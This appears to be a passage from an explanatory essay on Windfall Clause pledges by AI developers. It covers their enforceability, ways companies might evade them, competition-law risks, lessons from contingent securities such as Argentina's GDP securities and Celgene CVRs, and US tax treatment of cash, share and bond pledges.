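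A court can also order a company to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. English judges usually refuse if damages would be an adequate substitute, and they may well consider damages adequate when the promise was to pay money. They also will not order a company to break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith. A charity could therefore receive tiny damages and no other remedy.

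*England & Wales & Windfalls* concludes that these remedies could not stop a determined developer from breaking its promise, and advises English developers to look for another country's law to govern the contract. Its author had not yet qualified as a lawyer and shelved the project in 2023, so a practicing lawyer should check the conclusion before anyone relies on it. The worry about early breaches still seems sound.

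### When breaking the promise pays

Let *D* be the payment owed, *p* the probability that the company loses in court, and *C* its legal costs. Keeping the promise costs *D*. Breaking it costs *pD* + *C* on average, which is cheaper whenever

*p* < 1 − *C* / *D*

Suppose the company owes $258 billion for the year and a lawsuit would cost it $1 billion. The table shows what the company can expect to pay if it refuses to honor the promise. The last column assumes that a court ruling against the company awards only a tenth of the sum because the court considers most of the loss speculative.

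| Chance that the company loses | Expected cost of refusing, full award | Expected saving, full award | Expected cost of refusing, award of one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $233 billion | $25 billion | $24 billion |
| 60% | $156 billion | $102 billion | $16 billion |
| 30% | $78 billion | $180 billion | $9 billion |

The company gains by refusing to pay unless its chance of losing in court is above 99.6%. Legal costs matter more when the debt is smaller. A company with profits of 0.5% of gross world product owes only $4.9 billion and gains by refusing only if its chance of losing is below about 80%. A company might therefore make its small early payments on time and still have good reason to refuse the first large one.

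If the company had a 60% chance of losing in court, the court would have to award about $428 billion, two-thirds more than the company owed, to remove the gain from not paying. The contract could specify a surcharge of that size, but English courts do not enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the recipient's legitimate interest, and American courts have a similar rule.

The formula leaves out what a company loses outside court. Employees might leave and customers might object, though the loss of goodwill would have to be very large to outweigh $102 billion a year. Government reactions could cost the company more. A legislature already considering a special tax on AI profits could easily justify imposing it on a company that had just broken a promise to share those profits.

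O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company should agree to pay the recipient's legal fees and give it access to any AI that would help in litigation. Both would help a charity facing a far richer opponent. They also acknowledge that a company with a windfall would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. In Britain, Parliament could pass a law cancelling the contract.

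### Why shares may be easier to enforce

English courts sometimes treat shares in a private company as unique, because the recipient may be unable to buy them elsewhere, and order their delivery. *England & Wales & Windfalls* describes this as an advantage of pledging shares rather than money. A charity that obtained such an order would not have to persuade a judge that the shares will one day be worth trillions.

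A court is unlikely to order the company to deliver the promised shares if they are ordinary shares in a listed company, because the recipient could use its damages to buy them on the stock exchange. The company should instead promise a special class of shares that the recipient cannot buy from anyone else. Letting the company pay cash if it cannot issue the shares could weaken the recipient's claim to them, because a judge could take that as a sign that cash is good enough.

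If the company issues junior shares at signing, no court has to order their delivery, and the directors owe duties to the recipient as a shareholder. But the shares have to be in the company that records the profits. A trust that held shares only in DeepMind could miss out on the profits from DeepMind's work, because Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, might be able to record them elsewhere in the group.

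The price of this route is that the existing owners have to agree. Under the default rules for English companies:

- a simple majority of shareholders must authorize the new shares;
- a 75% majority must set aside the existing owners' right to buy new shares before outsiders can;
- a 75% majority must also approve any new class of shares.

Investors with just over a quarter of the votes can therefore block the plan. DeepMind has no outside investors who could do so, since Alphabet owns all of it. A start-up's founders usually control enough votes in the early years to write the necessary permission into the company's rules. After several rounds of fundraising, they may need the consent of the investors whose shares the pledge would dilute. In the United States, creating a new class of shares can require amending the company's charter.

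Any shareholder votes needed to issue the shares should take place when the company signs the agreement. If only the directors promise to issue shares after a windfall, the recipient may depend on the votes of shareholders who did not make the promise and would gain by voting against it.

### Ways around the promise

The simplest way around a pledge is to earn the money in a company that did not sign it. The parent company should therefore sign, and the contract should count every subsidiary's worldwide profits. The developer's owners could still set up a separate company outside the group, transfer the software to it, and have the developer pay so much to use the software that it reported no profit, while they collected the fee. To prevent this, the contract could cover every company under the same control and limit such fees to a market price. American courts can also reverse some transfers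 that a company makes to cheat its creditors.

Selling the technology is a harder case. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a sale would gain the owners nothing, because the price counts as profit covered by the pledge. Selling the technology for less than it was worth would only hurt the company's shareholders.

Suppose the company sells its technology at full value, for $10 trillion, after everyone knows what it can do. If the technology cost almost nothing on the company's books, the company would owe about $1.8 trillion under the illustrative schedule at the 2026 level of GWP. If it instead sells earlier for $1 trillion, while a windfall is still uncertain, it owes only $8.8 billion. If the technology then earns 2% of GWP every year, a buyer that never signed the promise owes nothing, whereas the original company would have owed $258 billion a year.

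A buyer could pay the developer in installments just below the level that triggers the pledge and pay the rest directly to the developer's shareholders. The shareholders would not have to accept a low price, and they and the buyer could divide what the charity would have received.

A contract can forbid the sale or exclusive licensing of important technology unless the buyer takes over the pledge. *England & Wales & Windfalls* also suggests that the developer give the recipient a day's notice before it transfers technology to another company in return for shares, so that the recipient can ask a court to stop the deal. A day is very little time to prepare such a case, but developers would resist a longer period because they often need to keep negotiations secret. A notice rule also doesn't help much if a developer licenses a system before anyone realizes how valuable it is.

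Because nobody can list every way to evade the pledge in advance, the contract also needs a general duty to act in good faith. American law includes this duty in every contract. English courts have traditionally disliked it, and in 2013 the Court of Appeal confined an explicit good-faith clause to two specific matters. In 2020 the High Court, a lower court, took a broader view and required the parties to be honest and faithful to their agreed purpose. *England & Wales & Windfalls* advises drafters to state the pledge's purpose at the start of the contract and to combine a general duty of good faith with a list of forbidden acts. Drafters could also choose Canadian law, which treats good faith as a general principle of contracts.

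Dividends paid before the recipient gets its money are easier to deal with. A binding debt to the recipient reduces the surplus from which a Delaware company may pay dividends. Delaware law makes a narrow exception for dividends out of recent profits, so the contract should require the company to pay the recipient before shareholders. It should also measure profit before any payment to shareholders. The company could still pay shareholders most of its cash during the year, before it knows how much it owes the recipient, but quarterly payments to the recipient would reduce that risk.

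The company can also try to renegotiate, and how much it can gain depends on the odds in court. If it has a 60% chance of losing a case over $258 billion, it should be willing to pay up to about $156 billion to settle. A recipient with legal costs of $1 billion should accept anything above about $154 billion. A settlement in that range would legally reduce the promised payment by about 40%.

A recipient under the company's influence might settle for much less than it was promised, as critics say OpenAI's nonprofit did when it gave up the profit cap. Usually only a state attorney general can sue the managers of an American charity for misusing its assets, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The law professor Geoffrey Manne has proposed that charities give an outside body the right to monitor and sue their managers. O'Keefe and colleagues want this mainly to prevent a distributor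 from misspending the windfall, but the body could also challenge a settlement that gave too much away.

### When several developers sign

Competition law limits agreements between rivals, and a pledge that all the leading developers sign could look like one. British law prohibits "concerted practices" that distort competition, even if the companies have no written agreement. In 2016 the European Commission applied the equivalent European rule to shipping companies that had publicly announced future price increases. Developers that prominently advertised their pledges and urged rivals to join might be suspected of signaling that they would have less money to spend on research.

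*England & Wales & Windfalls* considers such a finding unlikely, but it would void the pledges, and the companies could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Their directors could face disqualification or criminal penalties. The post advises signatories not to publicize their pledges or encourage others to sign. Signatories who followed that advice would lose much of the goodwill that is supposed to make signing worthwhile.

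It would also rule out the arrangement that Bova and colleagues model, in which the pledge takes effect only if every competitor joins. A recipient that promised each developer the others would sign might already be breaking British law. Agreements that promote technical or economic progress can be exempt, but the British authority has interpreted progress narrowly. Developers could ask it for a non-binding opinion before signing.

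American authorities may be more relaxed. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2015 Federal Trade Commission post acknowledging that companies can cooperate on social responsibility without harming competition. In the 1960s and 1970s, leading American companies also formed an informal "5 percent club", whose members gave that share of their pre-tax earnings to charity. Neither example involved rivals making their promises conditional on one another.

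A developer that had earned a windfall might even welcome a British ruling against it, because paying a fine and being freed from the promise could cost less than keeping it. Suppose the developer's profits are 2% of GWP. With a profit margin of 20%, its revenue is 10% of GWP and the largest possible fine is about $1.24 trillion, equal to nearly five years of payments under the pledge. With a margin of 50%, the largest fine is about $494 billion, or less than two years of payments. In either case, the company would save money if the windfall lasted longer than that.

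## What earlier contingent securities paid

Governments, banks and drug companies have issued securities that pay only after an uncertain event. Some paid quickly and in full, while others led to years of argument between the issuer and the holders over whether the event had happened. The design of the trigger explains much of the difference.

### Argentina and the new price base

Argentina defaulted in 2001, and in 2005 and 2010 it swapped most of its old bonds for new ones worth much less. It also offered securities linked to its gross domestic product (GDP) as part of the swaps. A&O Shearman's *Perhaps cry for me* (2024) calls them a sweetener for investors who were optimistic about the country's recovery.

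The contract included a base case, a forecast of GDP for each year. A payment was due for any year in which real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) was above the forecast level and had grown faster than forecast. The payment came from a pool equal to 5% of the difference between actual and forecast output, so output $20 billion above the forecast would create a $1 billion pool. Payments would stop once holders had received 48 cents for each dollar of face value.

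Argentina grew much faster than the forecast for most of the following years and paid roughly $10 billion by the end of 2012. In 2014, according to Fountain Court Chambers, Argentina began to calculate real GDP in 2004 prices instead of 1993 prices. On the new basis, growth in 2013 was about 3.0%, just short of the 3.22% in the base case, and the government concluded that it owed nothing for that year.

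Statistical offices routinely change their base year, so the contract required an adjustment to the forecast when that happened, but the two sides disagreed about how to make it. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *GDP coupon case*, the English courts treated the dispute as a question about the contract's wording, not about whether Argentina had miscalculated its GDP in bad faith. An honest issuer can therefore still be held liable if the formula is badly drafted.

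Four hedge funds, which held about 48% of the euro securities, sued in London. The High Court had to decide whether Argentina owed a payment for 2013 and later years (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Palladian Partners v Argentina*, 2023). It awarded holders €1.33 billion, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award in June 2024 (39 Essex Chambers, *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities*, 2024). Argentina had to put up almost €310 million before it could appeal. The judge who set that condition saw a "very high risk" that Argentina would otherwise lose the appeal and not pay (GB News, *Argentina must pay millions to bring appeal after losing hedge funds’ lawsuit*).

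The UK Supreme Court then refused to hear a further appeal. The holders' lawyer said payment had been pending for almost ten years (*Milei officials rage at opponents as UK court rules against Argentina*, Buenos Aires Times).

Six hedge funds brought a similar claim in New York for more than $650 million and lost. The judge held that the claims were barred, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that represented Argentina. Investors with much the same securities got opposite results from two major commercial courts.

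Under a Windfall Clause, the developer's own accountants would calculate its profit, much as Argentina's own statistical office calculated its GDP. A contract could require the company to keep reporting profit under the accounting rules in force at signing, as well as under any later rules. Holders of Argentina's GDP-linked securities would have had a simpler case if the statistical office had kept publishing the old GDP series.

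### Ukraine and growth after a collapse

Ukraine issued GDP warrants in 2015 in return for creditors writing off part of its debt. Unlike ordinary warrants, these gave holders no right to buy anything. Holders could claim a share of real growth above 3% in each year from 2019 to 2038, provided GDP in dollars was above a set floor, as Ukrainian News explains. Their share was 15% of the value of growth between 3% and 4%, and 40% of the value of any growth above 4%. Payments were limited to 1% of GDP until 2025, with no limit in later years.

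Ukraine's formula compared each year's output only with the year before, whereas Argentina's also required output to be above a long-term path. After Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's economy shrank by about 29% in 2022 and then grew by about 5% in 2023. That growth was well above the trigger, even though the economy was still a quarter smaller than before the invasion, and the dollar floor was too low to prevent a payment. Ukraine owed $665.4 million and did not pay it.

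The warrants could have become much more expensive during reconstruction. Interfax-Ukraine cites a finance ministry estimate that they would have cost between $6 billion and $20 billion from 2025 to 2041, depending on growth. Ukraine had restructured $20 billion of other debt in 2024 but left the warrants out, partly because they were complex and might require large payments, according to UNN.

Ukraine exchanged its GDP warrants in December 2025. Holders gave up warrants with a face value of $2.635 billion for $3.498 billion of new notes due in 2032, according to Interfax's *Ukraine completes GDP warrant restructuring* (2025). They also got some cash, and the interest rate on the notes rises to 7.25%. Ukraine needed the support of 75% of holders to retire every warrant, according to the Financial Express. It got 99.06%, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring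 of GDP-Linked Warrants*.

Whether the holders got a good price depends on expected growth. If $6 billion of payments were spread evenly over the 17 years and discounted at 7.25%, they would be worth about $3.4 billion, close to the face value of the new notes, and the $20 billion would be worth about $11.3 billion. A higher discount rate for a country at war would reduce both figures. The holders seem to have accepted a value near the low end of the ministry's range in return for payments that no longer depended on growth.

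The episode is a reason to avoid any trigger based on a single year's growth. A developer whose profits collapsed and then partly recovered could owe money while still earning less than before the collapse. A formula that charges only for growth above the previous peak avoids this problem. Ukraine would have owed nothing for 2023 under such a formula.

### A drug approved five weeks late

When the buyer and seller of a company disagree about what an unfinished product is worth, they can agree on a contingent value right (CVR), which promises the seller's shareholders more money if the product succeeds.

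When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene, another drug company, in 2019, Celgene's shareholders received one Bristol Myers share, $50 in cash and one contingent value right (CVR) for each share they held. According to the Second Circuit's decision in *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026), each CVR would pay $9, or more than $6 billion in total, if the Food and Drug Administration approved three Celgene drugs by specified dates. If the company missed any of the dates, the holders would get nothing.

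The FDA approved the first drug in time. It approved the second, the cancer treatment Breyanzi, on February 5, 2021, 36 days after the December 31, 2020 deadline. By then Bristol Myers had announced that the CVRs had terminated.

The contract required Bristol Myers to make "Diligent Efforts" to get the approvals. UMB Bank, the trustee for the holders, sued in June 2021, alleging that the company had not done so. According to BioPharma Dive, the FDA had found problems at two manufacturing sites the company planned to use, and UMB alleged that Bristol Myers had left necessary information out of its initial application. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The company had a strong financial reason to be late, because five weeks of sales of a new drug are worth far less than $6 billion.

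Instead of settling that question, the courts spent years on whether UMB could sue. UMB had replaced the original trustee, Equiniti, in December 2020, after a large investor complained that Equiniti was affiliated with Bristol Myers. Only registered holders could replace the trustee, and a central depository's nominee was the registered holder of nearly all the CVRs, as is normal for traded securities. The investors who owned the CVRs signed the papers themselves instead of asking the nominee to sign. Bristol Myers accepted UMB as trustee at the time, then objected more than two years into the lawsuit that the registered holder hadn't signed.

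Bristol Myers's challenge to UMB's appointment succeeded at first. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case in September 2024, citing an "inexplicable failure" in the appointment (Claims Journal, 2024). UMB filed a second suit, and in December 2025 Furman let part of it proceed, including claims for breach of contract and failure to act in good faith (Stempel, 2025). On August 13, 2026, the Second Circuit revived the first suit and sent it back to Furman. The court held that Bristol Myers could not contest the appointment after accepting it with full knowledge of the facts.

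The holders could not simply have sued for themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Shuts Down Lawsuit Over Celgene Investor Rights* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Furman ruled that one former Celgene shareholder had no right to enforce the contract. If a windfall claim is held in trust for the public, its beneficiaries could be in the same position, dependent on a validly appointed trustee that was willing to sue. The contract should therefore let someone independent of the developer replace the trustee, by a procedure that leaves little room for mistakes.

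A gradual deadline would have made the effort dispute much less important. If each CVR had lost 1% of its value for every week of delay, Breyanzi's late approval would have cost holders about 5%. Bristol Myers would still have owed them roughly $6 billion if the third drug was on time. The delay would have saved the company about $300 million, which is still a reason to be late but a much weaker one.

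### Warrants from the Chrysler and bank rescues

The US Treasury had an easier time collecting on warrants, whose value depended on a share price. In 1980 it agreed to guarantee loans to the carmaker Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy. In return it received warrants to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 each. Chrysler recovered, repaid the loans in 1983, years early, and asked the government to give up the warrants or sell them back cheaply. The Treasury auctioned them instead, and Chrysler won with a bid of about $311 million.

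Congress made warrants a standard condition of the bank rescues that began in 2008. When the Treasury invested in a listed bank, it usually received ten-year warrants to buy shares worth 15% of its investment at their average recent market price. So a $10 billion investment came with the right to buy $1.5 billion of shares at that fixed price, however much the shares later rose.

A bank that had repaid the government could negotiate with the Treasury to buy back its warrants, and if they could not agree on a price, the Treasury could sell the warrants to other investors. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had created to monitor the rescue, estimated in July 2009 that the first 11 banks to buy back their warrants had paid only 66% of what they were worth. Those banks and the sums involved were small, but Goldman Sachs paid $1.1 billion later that month. JPMorgan Chase did not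 reach an agreement, and the Treasury auctioned the bank's 88.4 million warrants in December for about $950 million. Altogether, the Treasury collected about $9 billion from its rescue warrants.

The warrants became more valuable as the banks' share prices rose, and the Treasury could sell them for cash. Nobody had to decide whether the banks had recovered or had tried hard enough. A charity could likewise sell a warrant on an AI developer if the terms allowed a transfer.

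Selling early also gives up most of a windfall. The Treasury auctioned its JPMorgan warrants, which had an exercise price of $42.42, for $10.75 each. When they expired in October 2018, the bank's shares were trading at a little over $100, so each warrant was worth about $60. If the Treasury had waited, it would have collected around $5 billion instead of $950 million. It had good reasons not to speculate on bank shares, but a windfall warrant is meant to keep that kind of gain for the public.

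### Triggers that missed the disaster

The Credit Suisse bonds were bank CoCos, which impose losses on their holders in a crisis. Their terms allowed Credit Suisse to write them off after a "viability event" defined in the contract. On March 19, 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over the bank and amended an emergency ordinance to permit a write-off. The regulator, FINMA, ordered one the same day, and bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs became worthless. UBS paid Credit Suisse's shareholders about 3 billion francs, although creditors are normally paid before shareholders.

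About 3,000 bondholders appealed. In October 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled in the first case that the order was unlawful (*Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023*, 2025). The court found that the viability event had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. Government support had given the bank cash to meet withdrawals but had not directly added to its capital. The court also found that no law clearly allowed FINMA to cancel the bondholders' rights and that the emergency provision was unconstitutional.

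UBS maintains that the write-off followed the contract. finews.asia's *UBS to Appeal Court Ruling on Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* reports that UBS cited a parliamentary inquiry, which found that Credit Suisse would have been insolvent without the rescue and unable to open on Monday, March 20. If both findings are right, the trigger measured the wrong thing, because a bank can have enough capital on paper and still collapse when customers withdraw their money.

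The bondholders have not been repaid. The court left open whether to reverse the write-off, and FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal, as did UBS. The lower court suspended the other cases until the Federal Supreme Court decides. The Supreme Court has since sided with the government in related disputes, dismissing a state liability claim and upholding the use of emergency powers (Feller and Frey, 2026, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*).

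Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of Credit Suisse bankers' bonuses and faulted the lower court for interpreting the law too narrowly. That ruling may help the Swiss regulator FINMA in the case over the bank's bonds, but it does not settle whether the bonds' own trigger was met. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) described the bond case as still pending on October 22. *CS-Übernahme* (Frank, 2026) reports that bondholders who sued Switzerland in New York lost their appeal in July.

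The World Bank's pandemic bonds had triggers that were easier to check but slow. In 2017, the bank sold investors $320 million of bonds. If a serious outbreak met several conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries. The conditions included a minimum number of deaths, spread to more than one country, a growing number of cases and a 12-week wait from the start of the outbreak. An outside firm checked them against figures from the World Health Organization (WHO).

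An Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the pandemic bonds paid nothing because no second country had enough deaths. COVID-19 met the conditions for a payout on April 17, 2020, 11 weeks after the WHO had declared an international emergency, by which time it had killed more than 100,000 people. The bonds and related contracts paid about $196 million to 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each. Investors in the riskier bonds had earned more than 11 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate.

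A recent proposal for AI catastrophe bonds would let each developer write its own trigger, since nobody can list every way that an AI system might cause harm. Accredited auditors would measure the system against standard benchmarks. Investors are supposed to discourage vague or overly narrow triggers by demanding more interest for them. But investors lose money when a catastrophe bond pays out, so a trigger that is rarely met benefits them. Investors bought the pandemic bonds even though the conditions excluded a large Ebola outbreak.

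Market discipline is even weaker for a windfall claim, because a charity that receives the claim as a gift cannot respond to a vague trigger by offering a lower price. Someone else has to examine the terms before the company signs, and the company should not choose that person.

### Who controlled the measure

| Security | Who controlled the measure | Cap on payments | Time to payment |
|---|---|---|---|
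| Argentina's GDP securities | Argentina's statistical office | 48 cents per dollar of face value | Yearly at first; almost ten years of dispute over 2013 |
| Ukraine's GDP warrants | Ukraine's statistical office | 1% of GDP until 2025, then none | About two years after the growth; the 2025 payment became part of a swap |
| Celgene CVRs | The FDA, though Bristol Myers prepared the applications | $9 each | Nothing so far, nearly six years after the missed deadline |
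| Chrysler warrants | The stock market | None | About three years |
| Bank rescue warrants | The stock market | None | Under a year for the earliest sales, several years for others |
| Credit Suisse bonds | The bank's accounts, then the regulator | Holders could lose their full investment | Written off in a day; litigation continues |
| World Bank pandemic bonds | WHO figures, checked by an outside firm | Total money raised | 11 weeks after the emergency declaration |

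The warrants and the pandemic bonds paid out without a major court case, and in both cases the figures that determined payment came from outside the issuer. An outside decision-maker did not protect the Celgene holders, because the buyer still controlled the work that led to the decision. These are only a few cases, and most are well known because they went wrong. Many CVRs and catastrophe bonds have paid or expired without anybody writing about them.

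A cap limits how much an issuer can gain by avoiding payment, but Argentina and Bristol Myers still ended up in court despite caps. Each stood to save a large payment by narrowly missing a threshold, over a billion dollars for Argentina and six billion for Bristol Myers. Ukraine's experience is a better argument for a cap. Its warrants could have required unlimited payments during reconstruction, so the government had a strong reason to retire them, and the holders lost their claim on a fast recovery. A developer might likewise leave a moderate claim alone but spend heavily to remove an unlimited one.

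### An issuer richer than most governments

A company with a windfall would earn more in a year than Argentina's economy produces. It could not claim, as Ukraine did, that it was too poor to pay, so the recipient would have less reason to accept a reduced payment. The company would also lack the legal immunity that protects much of a state's property, so a court could order the seizure of its bank accounts, and perhaps its data centers, in countries that enforced the judgment.

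The sums would also be far larger. A company would owe $258 billion for a year with profits of 2% of GWP, more than 170 times the roughly $1.5 billion that Argentina disputed in London.

The Treasury had more power than the companies whose warrants it held. When Chrysler asked for its warrants back, it had to bid for them. A charity facing the world's richest company would be the weaker party, and a government might side with the company or change the charity's rights by emergency decree, as Switzerland did to bondholders. Those bondholders were able to challenge the decree in court, but more than three and a half years later they are still waiting for a final decision.

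The recipient could improve its position by selling a small part of its claim at the start to investors with money and a strong reason to sue. The Argentine securities belonged to hedge funds that could pay for a decade of litigation and expected to profit from it. The Celgene investors organized to replace a trustee they distrusted. If investors owned a tenth of a windfall claim on identical terms, the public would lose that tenth, but the investors would have $25.8 billion a year at stake in the example above. The company would find it hard to disregard a ruling on what it owed them when it calculated what it owed the charity on the other nine-tenths.

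## How each instrument is taxed

A dollar that a company pays under a pledge costs its owners 79 cents if the company can deduct it from taxable income, and a full dollar if it cannot. O'Keefe and colleagues measure profit before tax and do not adjust for this difference, though they note that doing so might be necessary to avoid distorting companies' decisions. Federal tax law has fairly clear rules for gifts of cash and shares, but hardly any that fit a bond given to a charity.

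### Cash gifts

A company can deduct gifts to American charities and governments up to 10% of its taxable income. Under a 2025 law, from 2026 it can deduct only the part of its gifts above 1% of its taxable income. Quesenberry and Tucker (2025), in *Navigating the New 1 Percent Floor On Corporate Charitable Deductions*, describe two reasonable readings of the new rule. Under one, a company that gives 11% of its taxable income can still deduct 10%. Under the other, it can deduct only the part between 1% and 10%, which is at most 9%.

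The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation adopted the 9% reading in May 2026. According to KPMG's *JCT general explanation of "One Big Beautiful Bill" ("Bluebook")* (2026), the staff also acknowledged that Congress may need to correct the statute to reflect this reading.

Suppose a company has $100 of taxable profit and owes $20 under a pledge. Without the pledge, its owners would keep $79 after a 21% tax.

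| Treatment of the $20 | Deduction | Tax | Left for owners | Cost of the pledge to owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business expense, deductible in full | $20 | $16.80 | $63.20 | $15.80 |
| Gift, 10% maximum | $10 | $18.90 | $61.10 | $17.90 |
| Gift, 9% maximum | $9 | $19.11 | $60.89 | $18.11 |
| Not deductible | 0 | $21.00 | $59.00 | $20.00 |

A pledge could keep the owners' cost at $15.80 in every case by reducing the payment. The recipient would then get $17.69 with the 9% maximum deduction and $15.80 if the company could deduct nothing, so the recipient would bear the risk of a change in tax law.

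A company whose gifts exceed the ceiling can carry the excess forward for up to five years. In The Tax Adviser's example, a company with $100 of income that gives $12 deducts $9 and carries $3 forward. If it gave $20 instead, it would deduct $9 and carry $11 forward. If it then earned $100 in each of the next two years and gave nothing more, it could deduct another $9 and then $1, for a total of $19 over the three years.

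The carryforward is much less useful if the windfall lasts. Each year's new gifts count toward the ceiling before old ones, so a company that owes $20 every year never gets to use most of its backlog. Under the illustrative schedule, a company with profits of 5% of 2026 GWP would owe about $1.0 trillion a year in gifts but could deduct only about $556 billion. It would pay about $93 billion more in tax each year than if it could deduct the full amount.

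The new floor also affects the small payments that O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to make before a windfall. Those payments are always less than 1% of profit, so a company that made no other gifts could deduct none of them, assuming its taxable income equaled its reported profit. Quesenberry and Tucker suggest combining several years' gifts into one. A company with profits of 0.5% of GWP could pay $24.7 billion every five years instead of $4.9 billion a year, deduct about $18.5 billion and save $3.9 billion in tax. But the distributor would then get less of the regular practice the early payments are meant to provide.

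Past losses lower the ceiling too, which matters for AI developers that lose money for years before making a profit. A company can generally use old losses to cancel up to 80% of its taxable income. By Quesenberry and Tucker's formula, a company with enough old losses can deduct gifts only up to about 1.9% of its income before subtracting losses or gifts. In the $100 example, the company could deduct $1.94 of its $20 payment. But it would owe only $4.12 in tax, so it would have little use for a larger deduction.

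A company cannot deduct a gift to a charitable trust that will use the money outside the United States. This restriction does not cover American charities organized as corporations, so an organization that will distribute the money worldwide should probably be a nonprofit corporation, whatever its name.

### When a payment is a business expense

A payment to a charity is a business expense if it relates directly to the company's business and the company reasonably expects a financial return commensurate with the amount. The ceiling and floor on charitable deductions then don't apply. Whether a payment qualifies depends on the facts, so the company cannot choose this treatment.

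The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has let a stockbroker deduct payments to a charity as a business expense after the firm advertised that it would give away 6% of its commissions. A court allowed the same deduction for a textile mill's payment to local schools, because better schools would help the mill attract workers. Another court refused the deduction to a linen service that had given money to Christian Science churches, partly because the company could not show that church members knew about the gifts. Bloomberg Government's *New Corporate Charitable Donation Rule Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) advises companies to review which of their gifts might qualify, now that the floor has made the business deduction more valuable.

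The business benefits that directors expect from a Windfall Clause might well justify its expected cost of $649 million at signing, but they could hardly be commensurate with a payment of $258 billion decades later. No published ruling appears to settle whether the benefits of such a promise should be compared with its expected cost or with the eventual payment, so it is safer to assume that most of a windfall payment would be a gift.

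The company would have a better argument for a deduction if a regulator made the pledge a condition of a license. The IRS let a racetrack deduct the profits from special race days that it gave to charity, because the track feared it would otherwise get worse racing dates or lose its license. Even then, a company may have to spread the deduction over the years in which it benefits, as it would with 20 years of naming rights to a stadium.

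A company that pays its own foundation would also have to argue that the payment brings it a commensurate return, even though the foundation's rules allow the company only incidental benefits from the foundation's money.

### Donated shares and warrants

Under Section 1032 of the tax code, a company owes no tax when it issues its own shares, even if it receives far more for them than they cost to create. The section also covers options on those shares.

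The main authority on deductions is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 75-348* (1975). It concerns a listed company that promised in November 1974 to sell an educational organization 1,000 shares at the closing price on the day of the promise. The organization could buy them at any time from April 1979 to March 1981. The IRS allowed the company a deduction in the year of the purchase, equal to the shares' market value on the purchase date minus the price paid.

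This treatment is generous because the company deducts the full gain, even though new shares cost it almost nothing. Donors sometimes have to reduce a deduction by the taxable gain they would have made by selling the property. A company has no taxable gain when it sells its own shares, so its deduction isn't reduced.

IRS (2005) reached the same result in a private letter to a company that planned to give options on its shares to its own foundation. Other taxpayers cannot cite the letter as precedent, but the options resembled a windfall warrant. For instance, their terms could include automatic exercise at a set share price or a cap on the foundation's gain.

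The timing rule treats warrants and junior shares very differently, even when they pay the same amount. Take the junior shares and the warrant that are each worth $0.4 trillion when the company is worth $12 trillion, and suppose each was worth $2 billion at signing. The company gives the junior shares away at signing, so it can deduct at most $2 billion, which would save $420 million in tax. It gets no second deduction when the shares rise in value.

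The company deducts nothing when it signs the warrant, but has a $400 billion gift to deduct when the warrant is exercised. If it had taxable income of $1.2 trillion a year and made no other gifts, it could deduct $388 billion over four years and save about $81 billion. The warrant therefore has the tax advantage, but the recipient is probably safer with junior shares that it already owns.

Donating nonvoting shares before a windfall also gives the developer a single deduction, equal to the shares' market value on the day of the gift. Many developers would not have enough taxable income to use it. If a company worth $1.75 trillion gave away 5% of its shares, worth $87.5 billion, it would need a total of roughly $970 billion in taxable income over that year and the next five to deduct the whole gift. Dividends later paid on the shares are not deductible, because companies pay them out of after-tax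 profits.

If the shares have no market price, the company will generally need an independent appraisal to support the deduction. A lack of voting rights may lower the value, and so may limits on resale, as the IRS warned in its 2005 letter.

### Convertible bonds

A company that gives a charity its own bond has only promised to pay later. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 82-197* (1982) treats an option as a future gift, which the donor can deduct when the charity exercises it, and a promissory note works the same way. A company that grants a windfall CoCo should therefore expect no deduction at signing.

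The reasoning of the 1975 ruling suggests that the company could deduct the value of the new shares when the bond converts, but the IRS does not seem to have ruled on a donated bond. The company might not be able to use much of the deduction anyway. If a CoCo converted into shares worth $2.4 trillion and the company's taxable income was $1.2 trillion a year, the company could deduct $648 billion over six years, and the other $1.75 trillion would expire.

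The instrument also probably would not count as debt for tax purposes. Debt generally requires a fixed sum that the holder can demand at maturity, and the IRS has warned that an instrument whose holder must accept repayment solely in shares is unlikely to qualify. The closest commercial equivalent is a loan to a start-up that converts automatically into shares if the company goes public above a set valuation. Bozkurt and Bauer (2022), in *A Bridge Between Debt and Equity*, find the tax position of these loans unclear, even though the lenders lent money and can usually ask for it back if no offering takes place. A charity that lent no money and can demand almost nothing has a much weaker claim to be a creditor.

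If the instrument counts as debt, it may fall under the rules for contingent payment debt, which base the tax on interest estimated in advance. In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2002-31* (2002), a company sold a 20-year convertible bond for $625 for every $1,000 of face value. The bond paid no fixed interest, only extra payments in some circumstances. The company could still deduct interest at 7% a year, the rate it would have paid on an ordinary bond, or about $44.50 in the first year. A taxable holder has to report the same interest as income, despite having received little or no cash. Both correct their figures later if the actual payments differ from the estimate.

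These rules fit a windfall CoCo badly, for three reasons:

- They make an exception for an option to convert, but a windfall CoCo might convert automatically. Bozkurt and Bauer argue that the exception should still apply if any sensible holder would have chosen to convert, while conceding that the word "option" is an obstacle.
- They disregard remote events, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. A windfall with a 1% chance may be remote, but one with a 10% chance may not be.
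- They offer one method for bonds issued for money or publicly traded property and another for bonds issued for other property. A company that gives its bond away receives neither.

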